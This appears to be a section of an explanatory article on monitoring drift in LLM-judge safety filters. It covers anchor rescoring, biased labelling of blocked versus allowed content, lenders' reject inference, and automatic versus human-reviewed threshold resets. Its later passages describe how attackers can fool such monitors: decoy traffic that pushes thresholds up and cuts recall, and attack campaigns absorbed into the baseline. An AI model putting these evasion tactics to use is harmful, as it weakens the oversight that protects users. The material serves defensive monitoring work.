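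A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it lowered the product's scores. With the wait $W$ set at 300 items, the method correctly attributed the drift to the judge in 110 of 120 runs and wrongly attributed it to the product in the other ten. With $W$ set at 50, it made that error in 29 runs. In half of the 120 runs the product had also become worse, but Li counted "judge" as the right verdict in those runs as well. A team that receives this verdict therefore still has to check the product after dealing with the judge.

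Li repeated the tests on summaries without changing any settings. The method detected the new judge in 50 of 60 runs and correctly attributed the stricter prompt in all 120. The rolling test raised false alarms on 67% of unchanged streams.

These results depend on having enough anchors. With 50 anchors and one rescored every 20 items, the method detected the new judge in only 7% of runs. In another test, with an artificially harsher judge, the scores of so few anchors revealed the change too slowly, and the method wrongly attributed it to the product in 98 of 120 runs.

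Li estimates that the whole system costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every item. The system uses a cheap judge for all items and the strong judge for 30% of them, plus the anchors. A version that costs 21% as much misses most real declines in quality. The 64% version still identified only 41 of 60 declines on assistant answers, where the problem was confined to one topic.

Rescoring one anchor for every five conversations would add 20% more calls for an operator whose judge already scores everything. A busy service could use far fewer anchors per conversation. Detecting the new judge took about 500 items, or roughly 100 rescored anchors. A service with a million conversations a day and one anchor per thousand would rescore 100 anchors in less than two and a half hours. But it would need a longer waiting period, because the main monitor would process many more conversations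 between anchors.

The main limitation for safety is that Li's method looks for changes in the average gap, while a filter depends on scores near its threshold. As the Gemma upgrade showed, the average can stay almost the same while scores for weak and strong items move in opposite directions. A safety team could keep separate evidence scores for harmful and harmless anchors, and choose many anchors that score close to the threshold. It would also have to relabel the anchors when its policy changes, or it would mistake an outdated label for a faulty judge.

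### Outcomes that nobody sees

Fixed anchors can't show how well a judge handles new kinds of content, so an operator also needs fresh labels. But the filter affects which items get labelled, because operators rarely label those it blocks automatically or review those it allows. In the running example, a team that labelled only flagged conversations would find 800 harmful ones. Since the filter had flagged all 800, the team would calculate a recall of 100% instead of the true 80%.

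The team therefore needs random samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations. Netflix does something similar for the LLM judges that check its explanations of why it recommends a title. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how raters label about 300 explanations each week, including ones the judges accepted immediately, ones they accepted after revision and ones they rejected.

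At least three people rate each explanation, and their majority decides the label. The judge's agreement with these labels must be within two standard deviations of the raters' average. This avoids penalising the judge in weeks when the cases are hard for everyone. But if the raters become careless and disagree more, the standard drops, and a worse judge could pass.

A simple random sample of unflagged conversations contains very few harmful ones. The team can find more by sampling likely misses more heavily, then weighting the results to correct for it. In the running example, 167 of the 200 missed harmful conversations score between 40 and 54.9, a range that contains only about 8% of unflagged traffic. Suppose reviewers read 5,000 conversations from this range and 1,000 from below it. They would find about ten harmful ones, compared with about one in a simple random sample of 6,000. Each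 harmful conversation found in the range would count as about 16, because reviewers read one in 16 of the conversations there.

Pinterest samples content by risk score and number of views. Dobi and colleagues report that including the risk score made forbidden content 6 to 11 times as common in the samples. However, a few harmful items found among low scores can dominate the estimate. In the example, a single harmful conversation scoring below 40 would count as 908. The team still has to sample low scores, because a new kind of attack may score low.

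Using an LLM to label the sample saves money, but its errors matter when harm is rare. If 0.1% of items are harmful and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of the harmless ones, about half of its positives are false. A person should therefore check the positives before the team acts on them.

### How lenders guess at missing outcomes

Lenders have a similar problem because they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that testing a model only on accepted borrowers makes it look better than it is. Lenders use several methods, known as reject inference, to estimate the missing outcomes.

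The simplest method is to train a model on accepted borrowers and use its predictions to label the rejected ones. This can spread the model's mistakes, because the new labels come from the model. Another method, parcelling, assumes that rejected applicants are riskier than accepted ones with the same score, by a margin the lender sets using judgement. If 5% of accepted borrowers in a score range default, for example, the lender might assume that 7.5% of rejected applicants in that range would have.

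A lender can also estimate the risk of rejected mortgage applicants from how they handle other debts. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) uses whether they fell behind on those debts within 24 months. This measures real behaviour, but someone who misses a credit card payment might still have paid a mortgage.

The main weakness of reject inference is that lenders often can't check it. If decisions depended only on recorded information, such as income and past debts, a lender could learn something about rejected applicants from similar accepted ones. But if staff rejected people for reasons missing from the data, accepted and rejected applicants who look similar may differ in ways the lender can't see. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) notes that the estimates then rest entirely on expert judgement and nobody can test whether the model is appropriate.

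Kozodoi and colleagues could test their methods unusually well because they had data on loans that a lender had approved at random. They concluded that reject inference has only "modest potential" to improve credit models, but correcting how models are evaluated was more promising. Their evaluation method combines the known outcomes with many plausible sets of outcomes for rejected applicants. Using it to choose how many applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%.

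A safety team would make the equivalent mistake if it treated every allowed conversation as harmless when recalibrating or retraining the judge. Conversations with new code words would be labeled harmless, and the judge would become even worse at catching them.

Safety teams have little reason to guess the labels of blocked conversations, because they can get real labels much more easily than lenders can. A lender has to risk money to learn how a rejected applicant would have behaved, but a reviewer can read a blocked conversation without releasing it. If the filter blocked a request before the model answered, the team can generate the answer internally and label that.

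### Automatic resets or human review

Once an operator has detected drift, software can reset the threshold immediately, or a person can investigate first. Supporters of automatic resets point to the harm done by waiting. In the earlier example, where a judge version scores every conversation 5 points higher, a service with a million conversations a day would get about 65,000 extra false flags during a five-day investigation, even though raising the threshold by 5 points would fix the problem at once. Delay is more dangerous when the judge starts scoring too low, because harmful conversations get through.

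Software can also test an automatic change before accepting it. Sandoval and Topcu add a small layer to a guard model that estimates whether each verdict is wrong and reverses those that are probably wrong. When their monitor raises an alarm, the software retrains this layer on newly labelled items. It accepts the update only if, on separate items, recall is at most five points lower than before the drift and the false-positive rate is at most five points higher. After four failed attempts, it escalates the problem to the operator, who can retrain the guard model itself.

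Of 100 simulated drift episodes, 79 ended with an accepted update, typically after 600 labels. Only 44 of those updates improved recall, and the median change was only 1.4 points. Each recall measurement had a standard error of three to seven points, so some updates may have been accepted by chance.

Some people want a human to review threshold changes before they take effect, because software might return a metric to its target without identifying why it moved. Suppose attackers send the service in the running example 10,000 harmless conversations that look dangerous and score around 70, with a standard deviation of 5. A system that keeps the false-positive rate at 1% would raise the threshold from 54.9 to about 64.6, and recall would fall from 80% to 58%. Accurate labels wouldn't prevent this, because the conversations are harmless. A reviewer would have a good chance of noticing thousands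 of similar messages.

Repeated updates can also make attacks look normal. Sandoval and Topcu ran five series of consecutive attack campaigns. After each accepted update, they added the campaign to the monitor's baseline of normal traffic. In one series, attack material came to make up more than half of that baseline. Two of the five series ended when a new campaign raised no alarm.

An automatic method can also fail without anyone noticing. Leong tested one that gives old labelled examples more weight if they resemble new traffic. For three of the four safety classifiers, it gave all the old examples the same minimum weight, so it hardly adapted to the new traffic. Reducing the data to fewer dimensions before weighting it largely solved the problem for two of those three classifiers on one type of shift, but Leong didn't measure whether it helped with other types.

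Some problems need a change of policy rather than a new number. Netflix's raters found explanations that met every required criterion but were still confusing, which the agreement scores could have missed. So although drift automatically starts work on a new rubric, a person reviews it before release, and the old one remains available. In the five-week test that Kong and colleagues describe, the judge never drifted far enough to trigger this process, so how well it works in live use is unknown.

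The cause of the drift should determine whether the correction is automated. If the anchors show that the judge changed, and a score mapping restores the earlier decisions on a separate set of labelled items, software can apply the mapping immediately within limits that the operator agreed in advance, as in a change control plan. If the anchor scores haven't changed, the traffic probably has. Raising the threshold would then reduce false flags but let more harmful conversations through, so a person should decide whether to raise it.
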